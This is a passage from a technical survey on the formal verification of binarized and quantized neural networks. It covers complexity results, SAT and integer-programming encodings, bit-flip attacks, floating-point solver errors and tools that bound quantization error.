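and suppose that $y>0$ counts as a violation. In exact arithmetic, $y$ is always 0. With $f$ fractional bits and rounding down, the input $x=2^{-f}$ gives $h_2=0$ and $y=2^{-f}$, which is a violation. Every violating input has a 1 in its last place, so its denominator is $2^f$. Written as a fraction, it takes more than $f$ digits, which is exponentially longer than $f$ itself written in binary.

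The theorem may still be true. This input has a short description, "all zeros except the last bit", and perhaps whenever a violating input exists, at least one has a short description. A complete proof would have to show this, and also that the network can be run quickly on an input described that way. Without such a proof, the NP entries for linear specifications with a separate width are less certain than those for stored networks.

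The proof of the PSPACE upper bound similarly leaves a step unexplained. The carry in the multiplication stays small when a weight has few binary digits, like 3 or ¾. A weight of ⅓ has as many digits as the format allows, so each digit of the product depends on all the lower digits of the input. The proof shows how to compute any single digit of such a weight quickly, but not how the automaton multiplies by it.

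### Binarized networks and occluded images

Verification remains hard even at one-bit precision. Cheng and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying BNNs is NP-complete. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves it again by a similar translation from Boolean formulas, with a final neuron that outputs +1 only if every clause is true.

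Their new results concern occlusion, where a rectangle covers part of an image. They ask whether a rectangle of a given size can change the predicted class at some position. This problem is NP-complete if each covered pixel can take any value independently. The proof lets the rectangle cover the whole image and uses a first layer that turns pixel values below 127.5 into −1 and the others into +1. The rest of the network evaluates a Boolean formula, as before.

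If all the covered pixels must have the same colour $c$, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For a fixed position, the weighted sum of each neuron in the first layer has the form $mc+q$, so its sign changes at most once as $c$ increases. The colours at which these sign changes occur divide the number line into intervals. Within each interval, the first layer's output is constant, so the network's output is too.

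In Goyal and Dutta's example, a rectangle of colour $c$ covers four of an image's six pixels. The two neurons in the first layer compute $2c+2$ and $2c+3$, which change sign at $c = -1$ and $c = -1.5$, so it is enough to test one colour below −1.5, one from −1.5 up to −1, and one from −1 upwards. With $n$ neurons in the first layer, there are at most $n+1$ intervals for each position of the rectangle.

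However, the published algorithm tests only the breakpoints and one value below the smallest. This works when every slope $m$ is positive, as in the example. If a neuron computes $1-c$, it outputs +1 at the breakpoint $c=1$ and −1 for anything larger. The algorithm would test 0.9 and 1, get the same output for both, and could report the network as robust without trying any colour above 1. Testing one more value after each breakpoint fixes this, and the algorithm still takes polynomial time.

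The result has little practical effect for ordinary 8-bit images, because there are only 256 colours to try. A 5 × 5 rectangle has 576 positions on an MNIST digit, so trying every case takes about 147,000 runs of the network. The algorithm is more useful if colours can be arbitrary real numbers.

### Practical difficulty

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with solvers for real-valued ones. Membership in the same complexity class doesn't show this, because a polynomial-time translation between two NP-complete problems may still make an instance thousands of times larger. The class also doesn't determine how long a particular network takes to verify. Verifying quantized networks and verifying BNNs are both NP-complete, but Boolector needed hours for a quantized network of 890 neurons, and longer with each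 added bit, while MiniSatCS verified specially trained BNNs in milliseconds.

The shape of the activation function is one practical source of difficulty. A ReLU has two linear pieces, so 96 hidden neurons have at most $2^{96}$ activation patterns, each of which can be checked with one linear program. An 8-bit activation is a step function with 256 levels, which gives up to $2^{768}$ combinations for the same neurons. Henzinger and colleagues point out that methods based on linear programming are extremely inefficient on such functions.

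Linear approximations of a staircase are also weak. A verifier can replace a ReLU with an exact linear equation once it has shown that the input is positive. It can do the same for rounding only if the value stays on a single step. Otherwise, the tightest linear bounds on $y=\lfloor t\rfloor$ are usually $t-1$ and $t$. If a neuron in the next layer adds 64 such values, each with a weight of 3, the gaps can add up to 192 units before that neuron rounds its result. The approximation may then allow outputs that the network can never produce, and the solver has to rule them out by search.

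SAT-based methods avoid linear approximations but have to turn arithmetic into clauses. Fröhlich and colleagues give an extreme example, a four-line solver input for checking whether $x+y$ can differ from $y+x$ for million-bit numbers. At 14 clauses per bit, the two additions alone take 28 million clauses. Quantized networks use far narrower numbers but need many multiplications. Multiplying by the weight 85, which is 1010101 in binary, takes three additions of shifted copies, or about 670 clauses at a width of 16 bits. A layer with 784 inputs and 64 neurons has 50,176 products. If each took this many clauses, the products would need more than 30 million before any simplification, not counting the clauses for adding them together. A binarized layer of the same size needs no multiplication.

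## Linear and integer programming for binarized and quantized networks, from 2019

An integer-programming solver accepts a weighted sum as one linear expression, whatever the bit width, so it avoids the clauses that a SAT solver needs to encode multiplication. Activation functions are harder to handle because taking a sign, rounding and clamping are not linear operations. Integer variables can describe them exactly, but the solver first lets those variables take fractional values. The search time depends largely on how far this relaxation goes beyond what the network can actually do.

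### A sign neuron and its relaxation

Take the earlier neuron that outputs +1 when at least 3 of its 5 literals are true. Let $s$ be the number of true literals, and let $v$ be 1 if the output is +1 and 0 if it is −1. Since $s$ always lies between 0 and 5, two constraints describe the neuron:

$$s\ge 3v,\qquad s\le 2+3v .$$

Setting $v=1$ leaves $3\le s\le5$, and setting $v=0$ leaves $0\le s\le2$. This is the big-M encoding with the smallest constants that work, and it matches the two inequalities that pseudo-Boolean solvers take. A looser constraint such as $s\le2+1000v$ would also be exact for whole numbers. But if $v$ can be fractional, the looser constraint lets it be as low as 0.001 when $s=3$, while the tight one requires $v\ge1/3$.

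Even the tight version is weak. With $s=2$ the neuron outputs −1, but the relaxed constraints allow any $v$ up to 2/3. The relaxation is weaker still for wide neurons. With 200 inputs and a threshold of 100, $v$ can reach 0.99 when 99 literals are true.

The errors also add up across neurons. Suppose a second neuron has the opposite weights and the same threshold, so that exactly one of the two neurons outputs +1 and $v+v'=1$. In the relaxation, every literal can be 1/2, which makes both counts 2.5. Each output variable can then be 5/6, for a total of 5/3. To prove that the two neurons never both output +1, a solver must therefore branch.

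Narrower input ranges tighten the constraints. If only two literals can change and $s$ must lie between 2 and 4, the constraints become $s\ge2+v$ and $s\le2+2v$, so $s=2$ forces $v=0$ without branching.

### Attacking a network one layer at a time

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, used a big-M encoding to search for the strongest attack. Their program maximizes the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the predicted class, over all perturbations within the budget. The optimum is a benchmark for faster attacks, and on small networks the gradient attack was clearly weaker than it.

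One reason is that the attack uses the gradient of a different function. It replaces each sign function with a smooth one to get a usable gradient, and in a network with three layers of 30 neurons, the smooth version behaved very differently from the original when a single input changed.

The full program soon became too slow, so Khalil and colleagues split it into layers. Their algorithm, IProp, works backwards:

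1. Work out the ideal output of each neuron in the last hidden layer, which is whichever sign favours the wrong class.
2. Keep the neurons that already have their ideal output, and add a small sample of the others as new targets.
3. For each earlier layer in turn, solve a small integer program to find the activations that achieve as many of the next layer's targets as possible.
4. At the input, find the allowed perturbation that achieves the most targets in the first layer. Run the network on it, keep it if the attack improves, and repeat.

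The sampling in step 2 matters because a small perturbation usually can't achieve every ideal output. For networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, each layer's program took a few seconds to solve. IProp compared favourably with the gradient attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it only searches for attacks, so it cannot prove a network robust.

The published constraints let a neuron whose sum is exactly 0 output either sign, although the definition requires +1. Without biases or batch normalization, the sum of 100 random ±1 values is 0 about 8% of the time, so the full program could return an attack that doesn't work. Batch normalization makes exact zeros unlikely, and IProp's final run of the network would reject such an attack.

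### Sign neurons in a solver for ordinary networks

SAT encodings need every layer to be binary, but in some practical networks only certain layers are binary. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends Reluplex, the algorithm behind the verifier Marabou, to handle these partly binarized networks.

Reluplex first solves the linear constraints without the activation functions. If a sign neuron's output $f$ then doesn't match its input $b$, the extended algorithm corrects $f$ and repairs any linear constraints that this breaks. When repairs keep failing, it splits the problem into two cases, $b\ge0$ with $f=1$ and $b\le-\epsilon$ with $f=-1$, for a small positive $\epsilon$. Each type of activation has its own rules, so a network can combine sign neurons with ReLUs and max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values.

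The solver also uses a relaxation to calculate bounds. If $b$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$-1\le f\le1,\qquad f\le1-\frac{2b}{l},\qquad f\ge\frac{2b}{u}-1 .$$

These lines form a trapezoid, the same region that the big-M constraints allow when their 0–1 variable is fractional.

In the paper's example, $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the output is $y=\text{sign}(3x+1)+\text{sign}(-4x+2)$. Simple intervals give $y\ge-2$, and the trapezoids improve this to $y\ge-8/9$. The true minimum is 0, because the first sign is negative only when $x<-1/3$ and the second only when $x>1/2$. Splitting once on the first neuron is enough to prove this.

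Amir and colleagues tested 500 robustness queries on a binarized MNIST network with six small blocks and 90% accuracy. Marabou solved 458 of them with eight cores and 5,000 seconds per query. The choice of where to split mattered most. The best strategy favoured early neurons whose range was balanced around zero, such as −10 to 10 rather than −10 to 1. Splitting the input ranges instead solved only 218 queries. The trapezoid relaxation slightly slowed the solver overall but helped on some queries.

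They also verified an XNOR-Net, a partly binarized convolutional network, for Fashion-MNIST, and they describe this as the first formal verification of that architecture. Marabou settled 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. The 138 proofs took 9 seconds on average, and the 65 counterexamples took about 22 minutes. The result shows that the approach works on partly binarized networks, but it doesn't show that the approach scales, because the network had only five convolution filters and 71% accuracy. The paper doesn't compare Marabou with SAT solvers on fully binarized networks.

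### Two improvements to the integer program

Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, strengthen the formulation. They first avoid the boundary problem at zero. With 0–1 activations, twice the weighted sum is always even, so they place each threshold at an odd number between two of its possible values. The doubled sum can then never equal the threshold, so the constraints need no strict inequalities.

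Kim and Luedtke's first improvement is to let a single program choose the wrong class, where earlier work solved a separate program for each of the nine wrong digits. They add a 0–1 variable $z_t$ for each wrong class $t$ and require exactly one of these variables to be 1. The objective then contains products of $z_t$ and activations, which they replace with linear terms using more 0–1 variables.

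The second improvement adds constraints that every reachable activation pattern satisfies. The method goes through the network from the first layer to the last and asks two kinds of question:

- Can this neuron's sum reach its threshold, given what is known about the previous layer? If it never can, or always does, the neuron's output is constant.
- If neuron $k$ outputs +1, can neuron $i$ output +1 too? If not, the solver adds $x_i+x_k\le1$. Similar constraints cover the other combinations of signs.

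Each question involves only one layer and no big-M constraints, so it is much easier than the full problem. For the two opposite neurons above, answering the second question gives $v+v'\le1$, which removes the false total of 5/3. Constraints on single neurons cannot remove it, because even the tightest linear description of each neuron separately allows both variables to be 5/6.

This probably explains why an earlier technique by Han and Gómez, which adds the tightest constraints for single neurons, didn't help in the experiments. With the technique, 370 of 445 queries were solved, compared with 376 without it.

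The tests used nine MNIST networks with ten images each and a one-hour time limit. Distance was the total change over all pixels, so a radius of 4 allows four pixels to change from black to white, or many pixels to change slightly. The table gives the average radius that each method could verify.

| Hidden layers | Nine programs | One program | With constant neurons | With constant neurons and pairs |
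|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 1.60 | 5.45 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 |
| 300, 200, 100, 100 | 2.51 | 3.89 | 3.99 | 5.28 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

The single program helped most on wide networks, and the constraints on pairs helped most on deep ones. Over the 445 queries, finding constant neurons cut the typical (geometric mean) solving time from 212 seconds to 41, and adding pairs cut it to 26. The number of solved queries rose from 376 to 388 and then to 431. The typical number of branching steps fell from about 9,200 to 7, so preparing the constraints was most of the remaining work.

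Kim and Luedtke tested only one network with every pixel allowed to change independently. The average verified radius rose from about 4.6 grey levels with nine programs to 8.2 with both improvements.

### General verifiers on traffic signs

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has included larger binarized networks since 2023. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks for Enhanced Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) contributed robustness queries about networks that recognize traffic signs. Four of the seven competing tools produced results for these queries. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), one tool produced many of the answers.

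The benchmark has stayed difficult. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), at least 14 of the queries were each answered by only one tool, which found a counterexample in about 8.5 seconds. Such uniform times suggest that starting the tool took longer than finding the attack. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), at least eight queries remained unsettled. For most of the settled ones, a single tool again found a counterexample, usually within 4 seconds. General verifiers can evidently attack some of these networks quickly, but these results are little evidence that the verifiers can prove the networks robust.

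### Rounded and clamped neurons

For a quantized network, the encoding must describe rounding and clamping. Take the earlier fixed-point neuron with the sum $S=3x_1-2x_2+5$, a right shift by two bits, and a 4-bit output. The shift gives the integer $r$ that satisfies

$$4r\le S\le4r+3 .$$

For $S=16$, the only solution is $r=4$. To replace negative values with 0, the encoding adds a variable $p$ for $\max(r,0)$ and a 0–1 variable $\delta$:

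$$p\ge r,\qquad p\ge0,\qquad p\le r+M(1-\delta),\qquad p\le M\delta .$$

With $\delta=1$, $p$ equals $r$. With $\delta=0$, $p$ is 0 and $r$ cannot be positive. Four similar constraints cap the result at 15.

*QVIP*, the first integer-programming verifier for quantized networks, instead gives each possible output its own 0–1 variable. A neuron in the paper's example rounds $z=(9x_1-20x_2)/16$ to the nearest integer and clamps it to the range 0 to 63. If $v_j=1$ means that the output is $j$, the constraints are

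$$\sum_j v_j=1,\qquad y=\sum_j j\,v_j,$$
$$-Mv_0+\sum_{j\ge1}(j-0.5)v_j\ \le\ z\ <\ \sum_{j\le62}(j+0.5)v_j+Mv_{63}.$$

For $x_1=10$ and $x_2=2$, $z$ is 3.125. Only $v_3$ can be 1, because 3.125 lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so the output is 3.

This neuron needs 64 variables, but interval analysis removes most of them. If each input can change by up to 4 but cannot be negative, $z$ cannot exceed $9\cdot14/16=7.875$. The output is then at most 8, so nine variables are enough.

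### Integer programming against bit-vectors

*QVIP* used the Gurobi solver and compared its results with those of the improved bit-vector encoding of Henzinger and colleagues on the same 6-bit networks and queries. The table gives the share of queries each method settled within two hours on a single thread, with the bit-vector solver first and *QVIP* second.

| Layers | Dataset | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
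|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 64, 10 | MNIST | 100%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 73%, 100% | 55%, 100% |
| 784, 100, 10 | MNIST | 84%, 100% | 22%, 97% | 4%, 95% | 0%, 81% |
| 784, 64, 32, 10 | MNIST | 42%, 98% | 6%, 86% | 0%, 44% | 0%, 20% |
| 784, 64, 10 | Fashion-MNIST | 87%, 100% | 81%, 100% | 60%, 100% | 41%, 98% |

*QVIP* was typically about two orders of magnitude faster on the queries that both solvers settled. The networks in the first and last rows came from Henzinger and colleagues, who describe them as having two hidden layers. *QVIP* lists them with one, so the earlier bit-vector results may be for smaller networks than Henzinger and colleagues described. The third row shows how much difference a second hidden layer makes.

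More bits did not consistently make *QVIP* slower, although they had steadily slowed the bit-vector solver of Giacobbe and colleagues. For the network with two hidden layers and a radius of 6, *QVIP* settled 26% of the queries at 4 bits, 4% at 6 bits, and all of them at 8 and 10 bits, where it took about a second or less on average. This is probably because the networks with more bits were more robust. Queries are hardest when the radius is close to the point where robustness fails, and a radius of 6 was well below that point for the 8-bit and 10-bit networks.

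*QVIP* can also find the largest safe radius by repeatedly halving the range of possible radii. On a network with 64 hidden neurons, it found this radius for 68 of 100 images at 6 bits and 59 at 4 bits. The radius averaged 9 grey levels at 6 bits and 5 at 4 bits, excluding the images on which the search timed out.

### PyTorch's arithmetic, with faster methods first

*QVIP* assumes that every scale is a power of two. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encode the scheme that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses, with arbitrary scales and zero-points. If $t$ is the rescaled sum before rounding, the rounded value is an integer $r$ with

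$$r-t\le0.5,\qquad t-r\le0.5-\varepsilon .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ replaces a strict inequality, and the constraints round halves up. Big-M constraints then encode the clamp. A ReLU adds no further constraints, because it only raises the clamp's lower limit to the zero-point.

Their tool, EQV, uses Marabou to propagate bounds through the network, which sometimes proves robustness immediately. It also runs a gradient attack that uses the straight-through estimator. If neither method settles a query, EQV sends it to Gurobi, using the bounds to fix some neurons in advance.

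The table gives the number of queries, out of 100, that each version failed to settle within five minutes on 8-bit MNIST networks.

| Hidden layers | Radius | Integer program alone | With bounds | With bounds and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 100, 100 | 16 | 98 | 94 | 73 |
| 256, 256 | 4 | 67 | 11 | 10 |
| 256, 256 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| 512, 512 | 4 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
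| 512, 512 | 16 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| One convolutional layer, 4 filters | 4 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| One convolutional layer, 4 filters | 16 | 46 | 11 | 10 |

Bounds help most at small radii, where most images are robust, and attacks help more at large radii. On the convolutional network at radius 4, the full tool was more than 100 times faster than the integer program alone. Running the solver with 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

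With 30 minutes per query, EQV proved the largest network robust on 88% of the images at radius 4. At radius 8, it proved robustness on only 16% and left 82% undecided. This network has 1,024 hidden neurons, compared with 96 in the network given to the bit-vector solvers. Huang and colleagues also report far fewer timeouts for EQV than for *QVIP*, but the two tools verified networks with different weights and arithmetic, so they give the comparison only for reference.

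They also compared the quantized networks with their real-valued originals and suggested that the quantized ones resist attacks better at large radii. The evidence is weak because they counted undecided images as having resisted, and more of the results for the quantized networks were undecided.

### Faults in the stored weights

An attacker can also change the network instead of its input. In a Rowhammer attack, software accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. One flipped bit can change a weight greatly. In 8-bit two's complement, flipping the leading bit of 85 (01010101) gives −43.

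Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, ask whether any allowed bit flip can change a network's answer for at least one input in a given region. In their 4-bit example, one output weight is −1, stored as 1111. Flipping one bit can change it to 7, −5, −3 or −2. For the input (1, 1), the two class scores are 0 and −0.14, so the network predicts the first class. If the weight becomes 7, the second score rises to 1 and the prediction changes to the second class.

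BFAVerifier checks quantized networks against bit flips in their weights. It replaces the attacked weight with an interval and computes bounds for many flips at once, rather than verifying a separate network for each possible flip. An 8-bit weight has 8 single-bit flips and 162 combinations of up to four flips. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the interval and tries again. A mixed-integer program handles the remaining cases. The product of an unknown weight and an activation isn't linear, but the program can encode the weight exactly with 0–1 variables because it has only a few possible values.

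The experiments covered networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons and 6 million parameters, but tested only a random sample of the parameters in each layer. On the 8-bit MNIST networks, computing bounds took about 15 GPU hours, compared with 488 for checking each flip separately. For unperturbed images and single flips, the bounds alone proved 99% of the tested parameters safe. With image changes of up to 4 grey levels and up to four flips in one parameter, they proved about 95% safe.

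A network is still vulnerable when 99% of its parameters are safe, because an attacker needs only one that isn't. The result is still useful because it shows which parameters need protection. It assumes that the attacker changes only one parameter, which fits current Rowhammer tools. Only the networks' weights and biases are quantized, while the activations remain in floating point, so this is not bit-precise verification of an integer device.

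### Where SAT and integer programming each do better

SAT solvers are probably still better than integer programming for plain robustness queries on fully binarized networks, as they were in the comparison by Narodytska and colleagues. Khalil and colleagues attribute this advantage to verification queries having no objective to maximize. Another likely reason is the weak relaxation, which gives the integer solver little guidance near a neuron's threshold. Kim and Luedtke have narrowed the gap, but did not run a SAT solver on their networks.

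Integer programming is more convenient when a problem needs more than a yes-or-no answer, such as finding the strongest attack. It also handles different distance measures with small changes to the constraints. Amir and colleagues show that linear methods extend to partly binarized networks.

The ranking is reversed for integer networks. *QVIP* was much faster than the bit-vector solver of Henzinger and colleagues, who had doubted linear programming. One explanation is that *QVIP* doesn't have to encode multiplication in clauses. Another is that rounding to one of 256 levels is much closer to a straight line than a sign function is.

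### Wrong answers from rounding inside the solver

Gurobi computes in floating point. By default, it accepts constraint violations of up to $10^{-6}$ and treats a value within $10^{-5}$ of an integer as an integer. It can therefore give a wrong answer even when the encoding is exact.

Suppose $M$ is 1,000,000 and the solver sets $\delta$ to 0.00001, which it accepts as 0. The constraint $p\le M\delta$ should force $p$ to be 0, but it now allows values up to 10. Similarly, 3.4999996 should round to 3, but the solver also accepts 4 because that violates the rounding constraint by only 0.0000004.

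Errors like these mostly produce false counterexamples, which users can detect by running the network in its integer arithmetic. False proofs are more dangerous. If $\varepsilon$ in the rounding constraints is 0.0001, a value of 3.49995 can round to neither 3 nor 4. The program then has no solution for that input, even if the input is a real attack. Amir and colleagues similarly say their method is sound only if their $\epsilon$ is small enough, because the method excludes sums between $-\epsilon$ and 0.

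Careful encoding removes much of the risk. With tight bounds, the constants for a neuron with 200 inputs are around 100, so an error of $10^{-5}$ in a 0–1 variable shifts the constraint by about 0.001, which is small compared with the difference of 1 between neighbouring counts. With power-of-two scales, the sum before rounding is a multiple of a known fraction. In *QVIP*'s example the fraction is 1/16, so any positive $\varepsilon$ below 1/16 is correct.

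Arbitrary scale factors are harder to handle. If the scale factor is about 0.0005, roughly 500,000 different sums fall within an 8-bit output range. Some of them typically lie within a few millionths of a rounding boundary, a distance close to the solver's tolerance. Huang and colleagues state that a suitable $\varepsilon$ exists for each scale factor, but it doesn't help if it is too small for the solver to distinguish from zero.

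Even when a problem is well scaled, users must trust the solver, which also uses floating point to derive new constraints and decide which branches to discard. Solvers that compute with exact rational numbers avoid floating point but are slower. For binarized networks, the certified pipeline of Yang and colleagues produces a proof that a separate program can check.

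## Bounding the difference between a network and its quantized version, from 2022

A verifier can also prove a quantized network safe indirectly, by combining a proof about the original network with a bound on how much the two networks' outputs can differ. From 2022, researchers built tools that compute such bounds over whole input regions, for networks whose weights and activations are both quantized.

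### From a difference bound to a robustness proof

Quantization cannot change the predicted class if it moves no class's score by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region and the original margin always exceeds $2\delta$. Suppose the original scores are 5.0 for the correct class and 3.8 for the next-highest class, a margin of 1.2. With $\delta=0.5$, the scores become 4.5 and 4.3 in the worst case, so the prediction stays the same. With $\delta=0.7$, they could become 4.3 and 4.5, which would change the prediction.

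Separate lower and upper bounds on the change in each score can reduce the margin a verifier requires. If the change in class $j$'s score lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the correct class $c$ only needs a margin of more than $u_j-l_c$ over class $j$. Suppose every score can fall by 0.1 or rise by 0.6. The $2\delta$ rule requires a margin above 1.2, but a margin above 0.7 is enough. When all classes have the same interval, the required margin is the interval's width.

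### One neuron, analysed in two ways

Computing each network's output range separately and then subtracting gives loose bounds on the difference. Both ranges are wide because the input varies, and subtracting them allows for one network being at its highest value while the other is at its lowest, which may never happen on the same input.

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with weights 1.2 and −0.2, which quantization changes to 1.25 and −0.25. The inputs are 4-bit integers, the first between 6 and 12 and the second between 3 and 9. The original network converts an integer $a$ to $a/15$ and the quantized network converts it to $a/16$, so their inputs already differ slightly. The original neuron's output lies between 0.36 and 0.92. The quantized neuron's output, rounded to a multiple of 0.25, lies between 0.25 and 1. Subtracting the original range from the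 quantized one gives a difference between −0.67 and 0.64.

Difference analysis instead splits the difference into parts. With $x$ and $W$ for the original inputs and weights, and $\tilde x$ and $\tilde W$ for the quantized ones,

$$\tilde W\tilde x-Wx=\tilde W(\tilde x-x)+(\tilde W-W)x .$$

The first term carries forward the error from the previous layer, and the second is the error from rounding the weights. The analysis then adds the change in the bias, which is zero here, and the error from rounding the result, which is at most half a step.

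| Source of the difference | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First input, −0.05 to −0.025, times 1.25 | −0.0625 | −0.0313 |
| Second input, −0.0375 to −0.0125, times −0.25 | 0.0031 | 0.0094 |
| First weight, 0.05 too high, times 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Second weight, 0.05 too low, times 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Rounding to the nearest quarter | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | −0.194 | 0.133 |

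The new interval is a quarter as wide as the one from subtraction. Running both neurons on all 49 inputs shows that the true difference lies between −0.143 and 0.1, so the bound is fairly tight.

Next comes the activation function, which is a rectifier in the original network and a clamp in the quantized one. The rule for bounding the difference after activation depends on which of 18 combinations of parts of these functions the neuron can reach. In the example's second hidden neuron, the difference before activation lies between −0.204 and 0.123. The original neuron never outputs more than 0.2 and the quantized one never outputs less than 0, so the lower bound rises to −0.2 after activation.

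Repeating these steps for the output gives a range of −0.245 to 0.118 for the difference, whereas subtracting the two output intervals gives −0.354 to 0.330. The true range is −0.152 to 0.002. Much of the remaining looseness comes from letting every neuron reach its worst case at the same time.

### Difference analysis with an exact fallback

QEBVerif models fixed-point arithmetic with power-of-two scales, rounding to nearest, and a clamp after each hidden layer. Its difference analysis has two versions. One uses plain intervals, as above. The other keeps each bound as a linear expression in the network's inputs for as long as possible, so that errors with opposite signs can cancel.

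Zhang and colleagues tested it on five MNIST networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 3 grey levels. For each network, they used 30 images and asked whether the predicted class's score could change by at least 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, for a total of 150 questions. The table gives the average width of the difference interval at 8 bits and the number of questions on which the symbolic version proved the bound.

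| Hidden layers | Separate ranges | Intervals | Symbolic | Bounds proved, out of 150 | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 136 | 1.4 s |
| 100, 100 | 24.6 | 5.99 | 2.14 | 108 | 2.8 s |
| 100, 100, 100 | 55.4 | 40.8 | 3.48 | 86 | 4.6 s |
| 512, 512 | 32.4 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 128 | 21 s |
| 1,024 in each of four layers | 226 | 226 | 6.20 | 27 | 274 s |

The interval version loses its advantage as networks get deeper, but the symbolic one remains useful. The largest network has about 4 million parameters, far more than the networks that exact integer verifiers had handled. But its average interval is so wide that, if the other classes had similar intervals, the original network would need a margin of about 6 to keep its prediction. On the same network, the average width fell from 50 at 4 bits to 13 at 6 bits.

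On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the symbolic version did much worse at 4 bits than subtracting separate ranges. For the smallest input region, its intervals averaged 146 wide, compared with 0.70 for subtraction. Large rounding errors had grown from layer to layer, while the separate analysis benefited from the clamp, which limits how large a quantized activation can get. At 10 bits, the symbolic version did better, with a width of 0.01 compared with 3.67.

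If the difference analysis doesn't prove the bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks as one mixed-integer program and uses Gurobi to search for an input on which their outputs differ by more than the bound. The encoding can include the difference intervals already found for hidden neurons. On 2,700 verification problems about ACAS Xu and the four smaller MNIST architectures, symbolic analysis alone proved the bound on 60%. Adding the mixed-integer program settled 86%, and including the difference intervals raised this to 89%. Each problem had a limit of one hour on up to 24 threads.

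This second stage makes the method complete but requires more computation. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved that deciding whether the outputs of two networks always stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete. Finding an input that breaks the bound is therefore NP-complete, as is finding a robustness violation in one network, but in practice the solver has to search a formula that contains two networks.

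QEBVerif also bounds only the score of the class that the original network predicts. This isn't enough for the margin argument, because another class's score could rise by any amount. To carry a robustness proof over to the quantized network, a user would have to run the analysis for every class.

### All the outputs, in PyTorch's arithmetic

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, bound the difference in every output score at once. They call two networks δ-equivalent on a region if, for every input in the region, each score differs by less than $\delta$ between the networks. This is exactly the condition required for the margin argument. They also define a global version in which the region covers every possible input, including images that look like noise.

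Their tool, EQEV, models PyTorch's quantization scheme, with arbitrary scales and zero-points. They criticize QEBVerif for using a "toy" scheme, since a bound proved for simpler arithmetic may not hold for a network quantized by a standard package. EQEV also models input rounding. The original network receives a real number and the quantized one receives the nearest value on its grid, so the proof also covers inputs between grid points.

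The resulting mixed-integer program is too hard to solve as a whole, so EQEV splits it in two stages. It first separates the ways the property can fail, since a violation may occur in any of the output scores. It then divides the estimated output ranges into smaller ones. A cluster with hundreds of processors solves the resulting subproblems in parallel.

Splitting doesn't always save time, because some pieces are trivial but others are nearly as hard as the whole problem, and a small change to the constraints can change solving times unpredictably. EQEV therefore runs several solver configurations on each piece and takes the first answer. Huang and colleagues report that EQEV was the first tool to verify the equivalence of moderate-sized networks in reasonable time. It needed a computing cluster to do so, whereas QEBVerif's difference analysis takes seconds or minutes on one machine.

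### Zonotopes

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, November 2026) aims to compute bounds faster, without a mixed-integer solver. It represents the possible values in a network as a zonotope, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of noise terms that range from −1 to 1. Unlike intervals, zonotopes record when two values vary together. If $x=3+e$ and $y=3+e$, where $e$ is a noise term, then $x-y$ is exactly 0, but intervals from 2 to 4 for $x$ and $y$ would allow any difference from −2 to 2.

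Weighted sums keep this form exactly. Rounding and clamping do not, so the method replaces both steps together with a sloping strip that contains every possible output. For a 4-bit neuron whose value before rounding lies between −3 and 20, the narrowest such strip is

$$0.77x+1.73\pm2.12 .$$

Treating the two steps together adds one new noise term per neuron instead of two. A more precise version also requires the output to lie between 0 and 15. This "constrained zonotope" needs linear programming to compute the final bounds.

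The arithmetic uses the same fixed-point scheme as QEBVerif. Debbas and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table shows the average width of the difference interval over all outputs.

| Radius, in 8-bit input steps | QEBVerif, symbolic | Constrained zonotope | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
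| 13 | 74 | 112 | 175 |
| 19 | 194 | 327 | 512 |
| 26 | 435 | 706 | 1,108 |

Plain zonotopes took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average. Constrained zonotopes took from about 0.09 seconds at the smallest radius to 0.69 seconds at the largest, and QEBVerif took 0.42 to 0.66 seconds.

Constrained zonotopes did best on small regions, mainly because the symbolic analysis was very loose at 6 bits. At 10 bits and a radius of 6, QEBVerif had the narrower interval, 2.8 against 3.7. The evidence covers only regions around a single input point.

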